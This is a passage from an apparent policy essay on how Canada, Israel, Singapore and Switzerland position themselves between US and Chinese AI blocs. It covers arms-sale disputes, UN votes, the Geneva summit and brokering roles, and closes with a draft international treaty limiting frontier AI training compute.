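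Carney and Xi discussed AI only in general terms. Xinhua's *Xi says improvement, development of China-Canada relations right choice* (2026) lists it among the fields in which Carney wanted stronger cooperation. The Canadian account of the meeting included a promise of more cooperation on AI governance but no organisation or timetable. Canada banned Huawei's equipment from its 5G networks in 2022, has not joined WAICO and runs its large AI projects on American chips. It belongs to NATO and shares an air-defence command with the United States, so by Lim and Cooper's test it isn't hedging. By Kuik's broader definition it hedges somewhat, since it accepts American anger in order to gain a second market.

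### Israel's alignment with Washington

Israel has done much less to spread its risks. JNS's *Israel joins US-led Pax Silica alliance to shape global AI economy* reports that Israel sent three senior officials to the Pax Silica launch and that one of them, Avi Simhon, the prime minister's economic adviser, called its place there a "badge of honor". The others were the finance ministry's chief economist and Erez Askal, a reserve brigadier general who runs Israel's new National Artificial Intelligence Directorate. Participants pledged to protect sensitive technology from hostile actors.

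Israel also has direct arrangements with the United States. The two governments signed a memorandum on AI and energy in July 2025 and launched a strategic partnership on AI, research and critical technologies in January 2026. These add to a far larger military relationship. Under a ten-year agreement that runs to 2028, the United States gives Israel $3.8 billion a year, including $500 million for missile defence.

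Loyalty and close military ties to the United States have not always brought Israel the best terms. The short-lived AI Diffusion Framework put Canada in the top tier, with almost unrestricted access to American chips, but put Israel in the second tier, with a cap on purchases.

Israel does have something to bargain with. Nvidia bought the Israeli company Mellanox for about $7 billion in 2020, and its engineers in Israel design the networking hardware that lets thousands of AI chips work as one machine. Washington would hurt Nvidia, an American company, by cutting these engineers off. But Nvidia also owns their work, so they give Israel less control than ASML gives the Netherlands.

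Israel's leaders seem to find the dependence uncomfortable. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu said in January 2026 that he wanted to reduce American military aid to zero within ten years. Under his plan, Israel would develop more weapons itself and with American partners rather than turn to another patron, so it would still keep most of the shelter the United States provides.

### Phalcon and Harpy

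Two disputes over arms sales help explain why Israel doesn't use its technology to court China. The first was about the Phalcon, an Israeli airborne radar that can track many aircraft at long range. In the 1990s Israel agreed to fit one to a Russian-built plane for China for about $250 million, with more orders likely to follow. American officials feared that the radar might help China shoot down American pilots in a war over Taiwan.

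Israel answered that the Phalcon contained no American technology, so the United States had no legal right to block the sale. But members of Congress threatened to cut Israel's aid, and Prime Minister Ehud Barak cancelled the contract in July 2000, while he was at Camp David for peace talks hosted by President Clinton. Israel later paid China about $350 million, including a refund of what China had already paid.

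Barak had little room to resist American pressure. The United States was giving Israel nearly $3 billion a year. Even if China had eventually bought $1 billion worth of radars, a one-in-three chance of losing a single year's aid would have meant an expected loss about as large as the revenue. Israel also risked losing American weapons, intelligence and diplomatic support, which mattered more than the money. Washington let Israel sell the same radar to India in 2004 for about $1.1 billion, so it objected more to the customer than to the export itself.

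The second dispute involved the Harpy, a drone that circles over an area until it detects an enemy radar, then dives into it. Israel had sold China about a hundred in the 1990s. In 2004 China sent some back for work that Israel called maintenance but the Pentagon suspected was an upgrade. The United States suspended Israel's part in developing the F-35 fighter, held up other joint projects and refused to deal with the top official in Israel's defence ministry.

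In August 2005 Israel signed an understanding with the United States on arms exports, and in 2007 its parliament passed a stricter export law. Israel has sold China almost no weapons since. Israel lost more of its independence in the Harpy case than in the Phalcon case, because it gave up some control over future decisions as well as one sale.

Both cases suggest that an American veto over AI exports could extend well beyond American chips. Washington has formal powers over Nvidia's products that it lacked over the Phalcon. But even if an Israeli company built a valuable AI system entirely from its own technology, its government might still not let it sell the system to China.

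Israel continued to hedge in civilian business. It became a founding member of the China-led Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank in 2015, against American advice, and a Shanghai company opened a new container terminal in Haifa in 2021. American officials objected to the terminal because US Navy ships visit the port. But Israel also narrowed the opportunities for Chinese investment. Under American pressure, it set up a committee to review foreign investment in 2019, and the next year it chose an Israeli company over a Hong Kong one to build a large desalination plant.

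Israel has also hedged with Russia, so its caution over China is hard to explain by national temperament. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Israel voted to condemn the invasion but declined to send Ukraine weapons. Russian forces controlled much of the airspace over Syria, where Israel was bombing Iranian targets, and Israel needed them not to interfere. Israel was willing to annoy Washington for an immediate security gain, but China could offer it mostly trade.

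### Israel at the UN on military AI

The General Assembly passed its first resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023. The Assembly expressed concern and asked the secretary-general to collect governments' views, but banned nothing. A second resolution in 2024 set up further consultations in New York, and a third came to a vote in 2025. Canada voted for all three. Israel abstained on the first two and voted against the third. The United States voted for the first and, by then under Trump, against the third.

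Israel's earlier abstentions show that it wasn't simply copying its patron. It resisted the mildest of these texts when Washington supported them, and opposed them more openly after Washington changed sides. In The Hague in February 2023, it had already declined to sign a voluntary "call to action" on responsible military AI that both the United States and China signed.

Israeli diplomats argue that the existing laws of war are enough and that more precise weapons could spare civilians. They would rather discuss the subject in Geneva, under a 1980 convention on conventional weapons, where decisions require consensus and any country can therefore block a new rule. A small state that expected binding rules to protect it would usually prefer a forum in which the majority could restrain a powerful holdout.

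A treaty on autonomous weapons would restrict things that Israel already makes. Its army has used AI to help select targets in Gaza, and Israeli companies are among the main exporters of drones. The Harpy is one of the clearest existing examples of an autonomous weapon, because after launch it can find and attack a radar without further instructions. A limit on training frontier models would not restrict any existing Israeli project, so Israel's opposition at the UN is only partial evidence of how it would respond to a restraint regime.

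Israel also has reasons to distrust majorities. Arab and Muslim states kept it out of the UN's Asian regional group, so it had no regional group for decades, until a mainly Western one admitted it in 2000. The General Assembly criticises Israel more often than it criticises any other country, and the International Criminal Court issued an arrest warrant for Netanyahu in 2024. Small-state theorists assume that weak states gain from equal votes and independent judges, but Israel expects to be outvoted and distrusts the judges. It therefore relies on the American veto in the Security Council, which is one of the most unequal rules in the UN system.

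Free-riding is also hard to find in Israel's record. Israel spent nearly 9 percent of its GDP on defence in 2024, several times the usual NATO share, and American aid covered only a fraction of that. It contributes little to international work on AI safety and does not belong to the testing network that Canada helped to found. That would count as free-riding if Israel wanted limits on frontier AI and left the work of establishing them to others, but there is little sign that it wants such limits, apart from its signature on the Bletchley Declaration in 2023.

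### Threat, region and politics

Canada and Israel differ most in where their threats come from. Israel's enemies are nearby, and it fought Iran with direct American help in 2025 and again in 2026, so it needs to keep its protector's trust. Canada faces no likely invader, and its most pressing threat in 2025 and 2026 was economic pressure from its own protector, the United States. More American shelter doesn't reduce that threat, but rules and other partners might.

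Canada and Israel also have different alternatives to the United States. Canada could approach the EU, Britain, Germany and France, which are rich democracies that share its worries about Washington. Israel has no regional organisation that would shelter it. Pax Silica, whose membership only the United States could have assembled, also gives Israel a diplomatic benefit that Canada doesn't need. It puts Israel in the same group as the United Arab Emirates and Qatar, even though Qatar has no formal relations with Israel.

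Domestic politics seems to explain how far each country goes more than which direction it takes. Carney won the 2025 election largely by promising to stand up to Trump, so Canadian voters reward him for seeking partners beyond the United States. An earlier Conservative government withdrew Canada from the Kyoto Protocol, which a Liberal one had ratified, although the country's size and location hadn't changed. In Israel, technology companies earn about half of export income and arms exports reached a record of nearly $15 billion in 2024, so both industries have a strong interest in keeping American customers and avoiding new limits on weapons. But Israeli governments of left and right have stayed out of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Barak's Labor government gave way to American pressure over the Phalcon, as Ariel Sharon's Likud-led government did over the Harpy.

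### What is left of a theory built on size?

Canada has four times as many people as Israel and nearly four times its GDP. If size drove behaviour, Israel should be keener than Canada on binding rules and more inclined to free-ride, but the evidence suggests it is less so on both counts. Two countries can't refute a general theory, and Israel is unusual in most respects. But anyone defending the theory by treating Israel as an exception would have to say in advance which other states are exceptions, and the obvious criterion, a serious threat nearby, is also unrelated to size.

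Defining small states by their relationships works better, because Canada and Israel are both the weaker party in their dealings with Washington and both keep American shelter. This definition explains why Israel gave up the Phalcon sale and Canada gave up its digital services tax. It does not explain their other choices, which depend on whether the patron is protecting the small state from a danger or is itself the danger, and on whether other countries and institutions would treat the small state fairly.

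This suggests that if Washington settled its trade dispute with Canada and dropped the talk of annexation, Canada's interest in AI coalitions should fade, even though it would still be just as small beside the United States. If Canada kept up its efforts anyway, then fear of the United States was never the main motive, and Canadian governments want the rules for their own sake.

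## Which predictions hold for Singapore and Switzerland?

Singapore and Switzerland have a better claim than Canada or Israel to a middle position between Washington and Beijing, because neither has a defence treaty with the United States. Both are rich, depend on trade and like to host other countries' negotiations. In February 2026 the Swiss president, Guy Parmelin, announced that Geneva would host the 2027 global AI summit and called the city "the epicentre of multilateralism" (Digital Watch, *Geneva to host 2027 global AI summit*, 2026). RSIS's *The Strategic Use of Artificial Intelligence by Small States* (2025) attributes Singapore's nickname, "Digital Switzerland", to its good relations with both American and Chinese technology companies.

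The table gives the same kind of verdicts as for Canada and Israel.

| Prediction | Singapore | Switzerland |
|---|---|---|
| Seeks shelter | Partly borne out. It relies on American forces and chips but has avoided a formal alliance | Partly borne out. It is moving closer to the EU and NATO without joining either |
| Prefers binding rules | Partly borne out. It wants them for trade and the sea, and mostly voluntary ones for AI | Borne out. It led the talks on the only AI treaty, though it has yet to ratify it |
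| Free-rides | Contradicted so far. It spends heavily on defence and helps to test AI models | Partly borne out. It saves on defence because NATO protects its neighbours. The evidence from AI is thin |
| Hedges between the United States and China | Borne out. It keeps ties with both in nearly everything except chips | Partly borne out. It trades with both but has little to fall back on in AI |

### Singapore's position on the two blocs

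Singapore has signed Pax Silica and is still considering its invitation to join WAICO. When a member of parliament asked about the two blocs in September 2026, the digital minister said the government would consider the invitation together with its wider dealings with China and its other international work on AI. ASEAN, the association of South-East Asian countries, had no position on either group for Singapore to follow.

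Most of MDDI's published answer is about other forums. Singapore has a Cyber Dialogue with the United States and a Digital Policy Dialogue with China. The minister also belongs to the AI for Good Global Commission, a new body with American and Chinese members, initiated by the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency. The minister thought it "less meaningful" to compare initiatives one by one than to look at Singapore's whole relationship with each partner. A month earlier, American officials had drafted a letter that treated the two memberships as a choice between camps, and the minister politely declined to see them that way.

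Singapore loses little by waiting. WAICO will presumably still want a rich and technically capable member next year, and Washington can hardly punish Singapore for considering the invitation. Accepting would put Singapore's standing in Pax Silica at risk, while refusing would offend China, its largest trading partner. Delay would seriously hurt Singapore only if either power set a deadline.

Singapore has hedged like this in defence for decades, though it leans clearly toward the United States. It has let American forces use its bases since 1990 and has ordered American F-35 fighters. But it turned down the status of "major non-NATO ally" in 2003, and its forces hold exercises with China's. Lim and Cooper's test for hedging is ambiguity about security interests, and by that test Singapore comes closer to hedging than Japan or South Korea.

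Singapore also hedges in AI. RSIS lists investments there by Google (over $850 million) and Amazon (an additional S$12 billion by 2028), as well as a Huawei cloud and AI laboratory and an Alibaba pilot project. The national AI programme has built versions of its South-East Asian language model, SEA-LION, on open-weight models from both Google and Alibaba. RSIS quotes an unnamed AI developer from the region who asked, "What if the Western powers decide to turn their models off?" Washington did so eleven months later. SEA-LION would have kept working in June 2026, but Singapore has no comparable backup for Nvidia's chips.

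### Does "selective alignment" describe this?

Tran uses Singapore as a case of "selective alignment", which means siding with different partners on different subjects. Such a state makes real commitments, whereas South Korea, Tran's example of delay, tried to postpone them. States align selectively partly because governments disagree on what counts as safe or fair AI. Tran expects this disagreement to last because the models' behaviour is so hard to predict and explain. A country that copied all of the American, Chinese or European rules could end up incompatible with the other two systems.

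The description fits Singapore fairly well. Singapore has joined an American group on supply chains, talks to China about digital policy, and works with American and Chinese researchers on AI safety. The description fits worst for chips, where Singapore has no real choice of partner.

However, the label is more a description than an explanation, since nearly every trading country deals with different partners on different subjects. Tran also claims, more boldly, that such states influence how AI institutions are designed and how the great powers bargain. The best evidence for this would be Washington or Beijing changing its position on AI because of something Singapore drafted or certified, but Singapore's dealings with the two blocs have so far produced no such case.

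The WAICO invitation could be a better test. If Singapore joined and kept its place in Pax Silica, it would show that it can choose its partners by subject even when its main supplier objects. If it declined under American pressure, it would have been choosing only among the options Washington allowed.

### Why does Singapore favour voluntary rules for AI?

Singapore's Foreign Minister Vivian Balakrishnan made a typical small-state argument at a cyber security conference on 15 October 2026. He said that a handful of powerful states and technology companies must not monopolise the rules for technologies that affect everyone, and that consensus has to include small and developing countries. *Rules governing tech can't be monopolised by a handful of powerful states* (Chee, 2026) reports that he listed loss of human control over autonomous systems among the main dangers. He also warned that AI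 could escalate a conflict faster than people can make decisions.

He proposed a comparatively soft remedy, a "new compact" between governments, technology companies and the wider international community, with common norms and guardrails. Singapore also takes a soft approach at home. It has published voluntary frameworks for AI developers since 2019 and offers companies an optional testing toolkit, AI Verify.

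Singapore is willing to use binding law. In 2024 it banned deepfakes of election candidates, and its courts are known for strictness. But people who publish in Singapore can't easily avoid a deepfake law, while a developer of frontier models can avoid regulation by no longer serving the country. If a developer earned $20 million a year there, and a rule that only Singapore imposed would cost it $30 million to meet, it would leave. The EU's economy is roughly 35 times as large, so the same developer might earn $700 million there and would readily pay the $30 million.

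This problem should make Singapore want binding *international* rules more, because a developer can't escape a rule that every large market shares. Its signature on the September statement, which asked governments to explore an international institution, fits that reasoning. But Singapore probably also has three reasons to favour non-binding texts. It competes for investment from the companies that binding rules would restrict. It wants both powers to take part, and they are unlikely to accept much more than norms at present. It can also revise a voluntary framework every year as the technology changes.

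Balakrishnan's example of success was a UN working group on the security of information technology, which Singapore chaired from 2021 to 2025. The group was open to all UN members and worked by consensus, so the United States, China and Russia could each have blocked an agreement. Singapore's diplomats kept the talks going through the war in Ukraine, and in July 2025 the group agreed on a permanent successor.

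The norms did not protect Singapore much. A week after the group finished, Singapore's government disclosed that hackers known as UNC3886 were attacking its critical infrastructure. Security researchers at Google's Mandiant link UNC3886 to China, which denies involvement. Singapore's ministers declined to name any country. A small state that is attacked can cite a voluntary norm, but it may still decide that accusing the attacker is too risky.

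Balakrishnan also compared today's technology companies with the British and Dutch East India Companies, which raised armies and governed territory, though he said he hoped the two were not the same. The British company founded modern Singapore as a trading post, so the comparison means more there than elsewhere. If companies have that much power, a small state has good reason to negotiate with them directly, as Singapore does. Anthropic has signed a memorandum with Singapore on evaluating AI models, and OpenAI has backed the country's call for transparency about AI incidents. These arrangements may get Singapore's engineers closer to frontier models than a UN norm would, but they still depend on Washington's permission.

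### The Forum of Small States

Singapore has also tried to give small countries more weight as a group. The Forum of Small States includes 56 percent of the UN's members. A few years ago Singapore added a digital programme to the Forum, in which members share their experience. Singapore and Rwanda also published an *AI Playbook for Small States*, which collects members' AI strategies.

A ministry with three people working on AI can save months by borrowing another country's policy, so the programme helps with the staff shortages that Panke found in small diplomatic services. It helps less with frontier AI, because the Forum is an informal group of very rich and very poor countries that does not bargain as a bloc. Even if it did, its 108 members could pass most resolutions in the General Assembly but could not make the United States or China admit inspectors to their data centres.

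### Does Singapore pay its share?

Singapore does not free-ride on defence, since it spends about 3 percent of its GDP on it and conscripts its young men. Its record on AI safety is also good for its size. Its AI safety institute grew out of a research centre that the government started with S$50 million in 2022. Canada gave its own institute about the same amount, and Singapore's economy is a quarter the size of Canada's, although the Singapore centre also works on other subjects such as data privacy. Singapore helped found the international network for testing advanced AI and helped lead its 2025 tests of AI agents.

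A restraint regime would test Singapore harder, because it would be an obvious place for AI companies to move to. Manus, a Chinese start-up that makes AI agents, moved its headquarters there in 2025, and Meta agreed to buy it that December. The move shows how quickly an AI company can change countries when politics hampers its business, although Manus did not train frontier models and was not trying to escape a safety limit.

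Many companies also order Nvidia chips through Singapore offices and have them delivered elsewhere. In February 2025 Singapore prosecutors charged three men with fraud over servers that may have contained restricted Nvidia chips, in transactions worth about $390 million. The case suggests that Singapore's government will act against people who deceive suppliers about where chips are going. Shortages of land and electricity also limit the danger. The government paused approvals of new data centres from 2019 to 2022 because they used so much power, so a displaced laboratory might put its staff in Singapore and its chips in Malaysia.

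### What the Singapore Consensus achieved

Singapore's best claim to have brought American and Chinese AI experts together is a conference on AI safety it held on 26 April 2025. It invited more than a hundred researchers from eleven countries, many of whom were already in the city for a large machine-learning meeting. Attendees came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, from MIT, Stanford, Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and from government-backed safety institutes in the United States and China. Two Tsinghua professors, Xue Lan and Zhang Ya-Qin, helped plan the event with Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark and others.

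The resulting *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, published that May, sorts the open problems in AI safety into three groups: assessing the risks of a system, building systems that are trustworthy from the start, and controlling them once they are in use. The participants also argued that rivals can share some safety research without giving each other a competitive advantage. Competing aircraft makers share information about accidents, since a crash is bad for all of them.

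The participants agreed on what to study, but they set no limit on any model, and no government or company took on an obligation. The meeting took place ten weeks after the Paris summit, where the United States had refused to sign even a general statement, so getting the two countries' scientists to agree on a text was useful. They may have agreed easily because a research agenda requires nobody to give anything up.

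Joint work has since gone ahead mostly without China. The United States was a founding member of the testing network that Singapore helps to run, but China has never belonged to it. Singapore could follow the example of the Swedish-led seismologists by keeping a small group of American and Chinese engineers at work on one problem, such as how to check what a data centre's chips are doing.

### Switzerland's shelter and its dependence

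Switzerland has no army base or defence treaty to lose, and its most important protector is the EU. In September 2026 its upper house voted 29 to 15 to back in principle a package of treaties with the EU, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss Senate gives clear backing to EU treaty package* (2026). The package would secure Swiss access to parts of the single market. In return, Switzerland would adopt the relevant EU law as it changes and accept arbitration of disputes.

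When the Swiss government broke off earlier talks with the EU in 2021, the EU shut Swiss scientists out of much of its research programme, including the grants that many AI researchers relied on. They did not regain full participation until 2025. Shelter theorists would call the exclusion a loss of societal shelter, and it gave the Swiss a reason to resume talks.

Switzerland is also edging closer to NATO, whose members lie along most of its border. Swissinfo's *Switzerland joins NATO ammunition purchasing pact* (2026) reports that in July 2026 it joined an alliance partnership for buying ammunition. Switzerland spends only about 0.7 percent of its GDP on defence, a quarter of Singapore's share. An attacker would almost have to cross NATO territory to reach it, so its low spending is free-riding of the kind Olson and Zeckhauser described, even though Switzerland never joined the alliance.

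Switzerland depends on the United States for frontier models, which the EU and NATO can't supply, and its neutrality didn't help it in disputes over chips and tariffs. Swissinfo's *Switzerland caught in middle of US-China race for AI dominance* describes how the short-lived AI Diffusion Framework would have limited Swiss purchases of advanced AI chips. The framework would have put Singapore in the same middle tier. In August 2025 the Trump administration put a 39 percent tariff on Swiss goods, then cut it to 15 percent after Swiss companies promised to invest $200 billion in the United States.

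Ibrahim (2025), in *Switzerland's uphill climb to AI sovereignty*, describes how Switzerland has spent millions to rely less on American technology companies. The main result is the language model Apertus. The supercomputer behind it, Alps, is among the most powerful in the world, but it has more than 10,000 chips from the American company Nvidia, and Switzerland would need new Nvidia chips to replace it. Marcel Salathé, an AI researcher at the Swiss university EPFL, told Swissinfo that controlling every level of the supply chain is "completely impossible for a small country like Switzerland", and the government isn't trying to do so. A spokesperson for the Federal Chancellery pointed out that sovereign technology needs money and staff every year after the first investment.

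The scale of AI investment supports that caution. Companies worldwide invested $581.7 billion in AI in 2025, according to C4DT's *AI Sovereignty*, the programme of an EPFL conference on the subject. That is more than half of Switzerland's annual GDP.

Switzerland has some alternatives in Chinese technology. It has had a free-trade agreement with China since 2014, the mobile operator Sunrise built its 5G network with Huawei, and anyone in Switzerland can download Chinese open-weight models. This is hedging in trade and telecommunications, but in AI it is closer to ordinary consumer choice, because there is little sign that the government has arranged for a Chinese supplier as a backup.

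### What the neutrality vote means for AI

On 27 September 2026 Swiss voters rejected an initiative for stricter neutrality by 70.15 to 29.85 percent. The initiative would have barred "non-military coercive measures", such as sanctions, against countries at war. It made exceptions for UN sanctions and for steps against evasion, according to the text in a factsheet by the pro-European party Volt Schweiz. It would also have written into the constitution that Switzerland offers itself as a mediator. The Swiss foreign ministry's *Neutrality* (FDFA 2026) adds that Switzerland could have cooperated on security only if it was under attack or an attack was being prepared.

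The government campaigned for a "no", arguing in the Swiss Federal Council's *Neutrality initiative* (2026) that neutrality had lasted more than 180 years because Switzerland could adapt it. The result keeps open two options that might matter for AI. If members of a restraint regime stopped selling chips to a warring country that had refused to join, Switzerland could take part without waiting for a UN resolution. It can also keep exchanging information about AI-driven cyberattacks with NATO countries in peacetime.

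Switzerland's sanctions on Russia did not stop China and the United States, the two governments that matter most for AI, from accepting Geneva for talks on AI in 2024 and on tariffs in 2025. But supporters of the initiative had a serious argument that the sanctions hurt Switzerland's role as a broker between Russia and Ukraine. After Switzerland adopted the EU's sanctions in 2022, Russia declared that the country was no longer neutral and refused to let it represent Ukraine's interests in Moscow. Russia might have accepted Switzerland in that role if its neutrality had been stricter.

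Neutrality law would not stop Switzerland from joining an AI agreement, because it applies only to wars between states, and Switzerland already belongs to the main arms-control treaties. If such a war broke out, a neutral state could not make its territory available to either side, and would have to treat both alike when private companies export military equipment. The Hague rules of 1907 also allowed it to leave its telegraph cables open to both armies. Lawyers would have to decide whether a data centre in Zurich that runs one side's military AI is more like a telegraph office or a military base. *Caught between the US and China, can Switzerland stay neutral* (Ibrahim, 2026), written before the vote, asked whether a country that relies on other powers' AI and cloud services can still be neutral. It clearly can in peacetime, but in a war over Taiwan, its foreign suppliers might decide whether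 it stays neutral.

The law doesn't explain why Switzerland has stayed out of Pax Silica, so the reasons must be political. The most likely one appears in UVEK and EDA's *Austragung eines KI-Gipfels in der Schweiz* (2026), a set of papers about the Geneva summit released under the freedom of information law. In them, the environment and foreign ministries warned that an AI race could divide the world into great powers' spheres of influence, and presented Switzerland as a bridge-builder. A government that holds this view and wants American and Chinese ministers in Geneva has good reason to avoid an American-led group.

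Switzerland's absence from the first lists of Paris Call signatories is harder to explain. The Call is not directed at China, and Switzerland had signed the declarations from the Bletchley and Paris summits. Two possible explanations, both guesses, are that Switzerland was slow to sign or that it wanted to remain free to make its own declaration.

### The Geneva summit

Switzerland will host the next global AI summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. The Swiss Federal Council's *Switzerland to host a global summit on artificial intelligence in 2027* (2025) reports the government's decision to start preparing. Switzerland still had to compete with other candidates, because the host of one summit has a large say in choosing the next. India, the 2026 host, did not confirm Geneva until February 2026.

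The two ministries were unusually frank about their aims, which were to present Switzerland as a centre of AI innovation, encourage its smaller companies to use AI, and defend Geneva against rivals. They wrote that UN headquarters was trying to move digital policy to New York, that Gulf states were courting international organisations, and that American cuts were shrinking the ones already in Geneva. In a letter to possible sponsors, the ministers Albert Rösti and Ignazio Cassis added that a small exporting country "needs a rules-based global and economic order". This view fits small-state theory, but most of the aims concern Switzerland's own position rather than limits on AI.

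The government gave the summit no extra federal money. The ministries' draft budget of December 2025 came to CHF 5.4 million. They found about 3.4 million in cash, goods and staff time within their existing budgets and looked for another 2 million from sponsors and other sources. Britain had spent about 43 million on Bletchley and France about 11 million on Paris, by the ministries' figures. Geneva is cheaper partly because it already has conference halls and diplomats, and because the ministries planned for ministers rather than heads of government, who need more security.

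The draft set aside CHF 575,000 for communication and publicity, CHF 375,000 for lunches and coffee breaks, and CHF 85,000 for about five working groups that were supposed to prepare declarations or agreements. Officials' salaries come out of other budgets, so these figures understate the government's work on substance. Still, CHF 85,000 would not pay one good AI engineer for a year. Anyone who wanted the summit to produce a way of verifying limits on frontier AI would soon need to find far more money.

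In August 2026 the Swiss government chose the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust" for the 2027 Geneva AI Summit and appointed Fabiola Gianotti, who had led the physics laboratory CERN until 2025, to run the project. The summit's two priorities are prosperity for all and "trustworthy, responsible and safe use of AI". Its estimated cost had risen to about CHF 6 million. In *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), the Swiss Federal Council promises that sponsors will not influence the agenda. An earlier sponsorship offer had included a panel seat in the official programme for CHF 250,000 or more.

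Gerhard Andrey, a Green member of parliament, thinks the government has aimed too low. In *Der Genfer KI-Gipfel muss Resultate bringen*, Andrey (2026) calls for the Geneva AI summit to lay an international foundation for dealing with extreme risks, like those that exist for nuclear energy and large banks. He also wants it to set up independent testing, because developers still largely test their own models. Members of every parliamentary group backed a motion along these lines. He reports that the government hesitated at first but now supports it.

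Andrey proposes three Swiss models for AI governance. The country's National Test Institute for Cybersecurity could become an independent examiner of AI, as the Spiez Laboratory is for chemical and biological hazards. Geneva could host international standard-setting for dangerous AI, as Basel does for banking. A shared research laboratory could follow the example of CERN. The Basel model is the most realistic and the most modest. American and Chinese regulators belong to the banking committee that meets in Basel, but its standards have no legal force in a country until that country adopts them.

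Thomas Schneider, the Swiss ambassador who works on AI policy, expects many AI rules rather than a single regime. In *From New Delhi to Geneva* (2026), he compares AI with engines, which governments regulate through thousands of separate standards for cars, aircraft and factory machines. Aircraft rules are more uniform worldwide than car rules because aircraft cross borders. The comparison works well for AI in hospitals or banks but less well for frontier models, because a single model can power all those uses at once and the danger may arise before anyone has put it into a product.

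Swiss domestic policy follows the same approach. In February 2025, the government decided to ratify the Council of Europe's AI convention and adapt existing laws sector by sector, rather than pass a general AI act like the EU's. Switzerland therefore has a clearer preference for binding rules than Singapore, but the convention it helped write barely restricts the training of frontier models.

### Which brokering jobs have they done?

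Both countries have long records as brokers outside AI. Within AI they have mostly hosted, and the harder jobs remain offers.

| Job | Singapore | Switzerland |
|---|---|---|
| Hosting | Done. American and Chinese AI scientists met there in 2025 | Done. American and Chinese officials discussed AI there in 2024. The 2027 summit is still to come |
| Carrying messages | Done between Beijing and Taipei. No known case in AI | Done between Washington and Tehran. No known case in AI |
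| Drafting | Done for cyber norms and the high seas. In AI, only a research agenda | Done. It chaired the talks on the AI convention, but without China |
| Verifying | Done for chemical weapons. In AI, it tests models with partners that do not include China | Done for chemical weapons and the Korean armistice. In AI, only proposed |

Singapore and Switzerland are both strongest as drafters of international agreements. Switzerland's Thomas Schneider led the negotiations on the AI convention among 55 countries, including the United States. A Singaporean diplomat, Rena Lee, chaired the talks that produced the binding 2023 treaty on the high seas, which the United States and China both signed. Her success suggests that Singapore can negotiate binding treaties when the great powers will accept them.

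Countries carry messages between other governments in secret, so the lack of a known case in AI proves little. Switzerland represented American interests in Iran from 1980, and in January 2020, after the United States killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani, the Swiss embassy passed messages that helped both governments avoid a wider war. Lee Kuan Yew, Singapore's first prime minister, was a go-between for Beijing and Taipei. The United States and China usually don't need such help, since they have embassies and can telephone each other.

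Switzerland helped verify an agreement between American and Chinese forces. After the Korean War armistice of 1953, Swiss and Swedish officers nominated by the American-led side joined Polish and Czechoslovak officers to check that neither side brought in extra troops or weapons. They posted teams at five ports in the North and five in the South. The communist side obstructed the inspections, the Swiss and Swedish members rarely agreed with the Polish and Czechoslovak ones, and the teams withdrew in 1956. The Swiss had the mandate and the staff, but they couldn't inspect much without the host's cooperation.

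Chemical weapons testing is a more encouraging precedent. The Spiez Laboratory and a Singaporean defence laboratory both analyse samples for the international body that enforces the chemical weapons ban. Laboratories have to pass regular tests on samples whose contents they don't know, and at least two laboratories examine each real sample. Members, including the United States, China and Russia, therefore don't have to rely on any one country's honesty. A similar system for AI could give the same model to a Swiss and a Singaporean team and compare their results.

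Switzerland has a particular reason to want that kind of check. Andrey considers trustworthiness the advantage Switzerland has over both great powers, which he thinks lack it. But for decades Crypto AG, a company in the canton of Zug, sold governments encryption machines that the CIA and West German intelligence had secretly rigged. Journalists revealed the details in 2020, and a parliamentary inquiry found that Swiss intelligence had known of the foreign involvement since 1993. Chinese officials will remember this if a Swiss institute offers to examine their models. The institute would probably have to let them inspect its own computers and software first.

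## Is it better to join an AI restraint regime early or to broker first?

Singapore and Switzerland have offered themselves as hosts and go-betweens, while Canada has signed every major text on AI safety. As of early December 2026, there was no binding restraint regime to join, only two detailed proposals from private researchers, a request from the head of the UN, and some direct talks between Washington and Beijing. A government can still choose which role to prepare for, and the best choice depends a good deal on what kind of agreement it expects.

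### A draft treaty led by the United States and China

The fullest proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley, California, which believes that superintelligent AI built with present methods would probably kill everyone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains fifteen draft articles that would halt progress in general-purpose AI, possibly for decades. People could keep using existing models.

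The draft limits training by the number of arithmetic operations a computer performs.

| Size of training run | Rule for members |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Allowed with approved methods, if American and Chinese inspectors at the site both agree in writing |
| Over 10²⁴ | Banned |
| Over 10²³, when adapting an existing model | Banned |

These limits are low. According to MIRI's *Summary*, developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10²⁵ operations by 2025, starting with GPT-4.

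Inspectors would enforce the limits mainly by watching chips. Members would have to place any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s need about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴, so a small hidden cluster would be of limited use for cheating. Members would register their clusters within 120 days, give two weeks' notice before moving chips, and open a suspicious site within 24 hours of a formal demand. The draft also restricts some research, because better methods would let developers train dangerous models below the limits.

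Members could keep buying AI chips, normally with approval. Non-members would normally get neither chips nor the equipment to make them, and MIRI suggests that members also ban imports of AI services developed in non-member countries. If any country seemed to be building superintelligence, members could impose sanctions, sabotage its computers and, as a last resort, bomb its data centres. A member could leave on twelve months' notice, but it would first have to give up or disable its large clusters.

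Chips are therefore the club good that would attract members. The draft bans chip exports to non-members, but a non-member could still rent monitored chips in a member country over the internet, so a small state that mostly rents its computing would lose less by staying out than the export ban suggests. Scher and colleagues note that members could ban such rentals too.

### What would a small member get?

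The draft gives small members very little power. An Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, would set policy, approve inspections and amend the treaty for all members. Either country could veto a decision. The council could later admit states with particular leverage over AI. Other members could make recommendations and attend a review conference every three years. Singapore, for example, could ask for an inspection of an American data centre, but Washington could refuse.

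Small-state theorists expect weak countries to like binding rules because the rules also bind strong ones. In this treaty, however, the two strong powers would decide when to check themselves. Each would watch the other closely, which might be enough to make both comply, but a small member would depend on that rivalry continuing. The two powers would at least pay for the regular budget.

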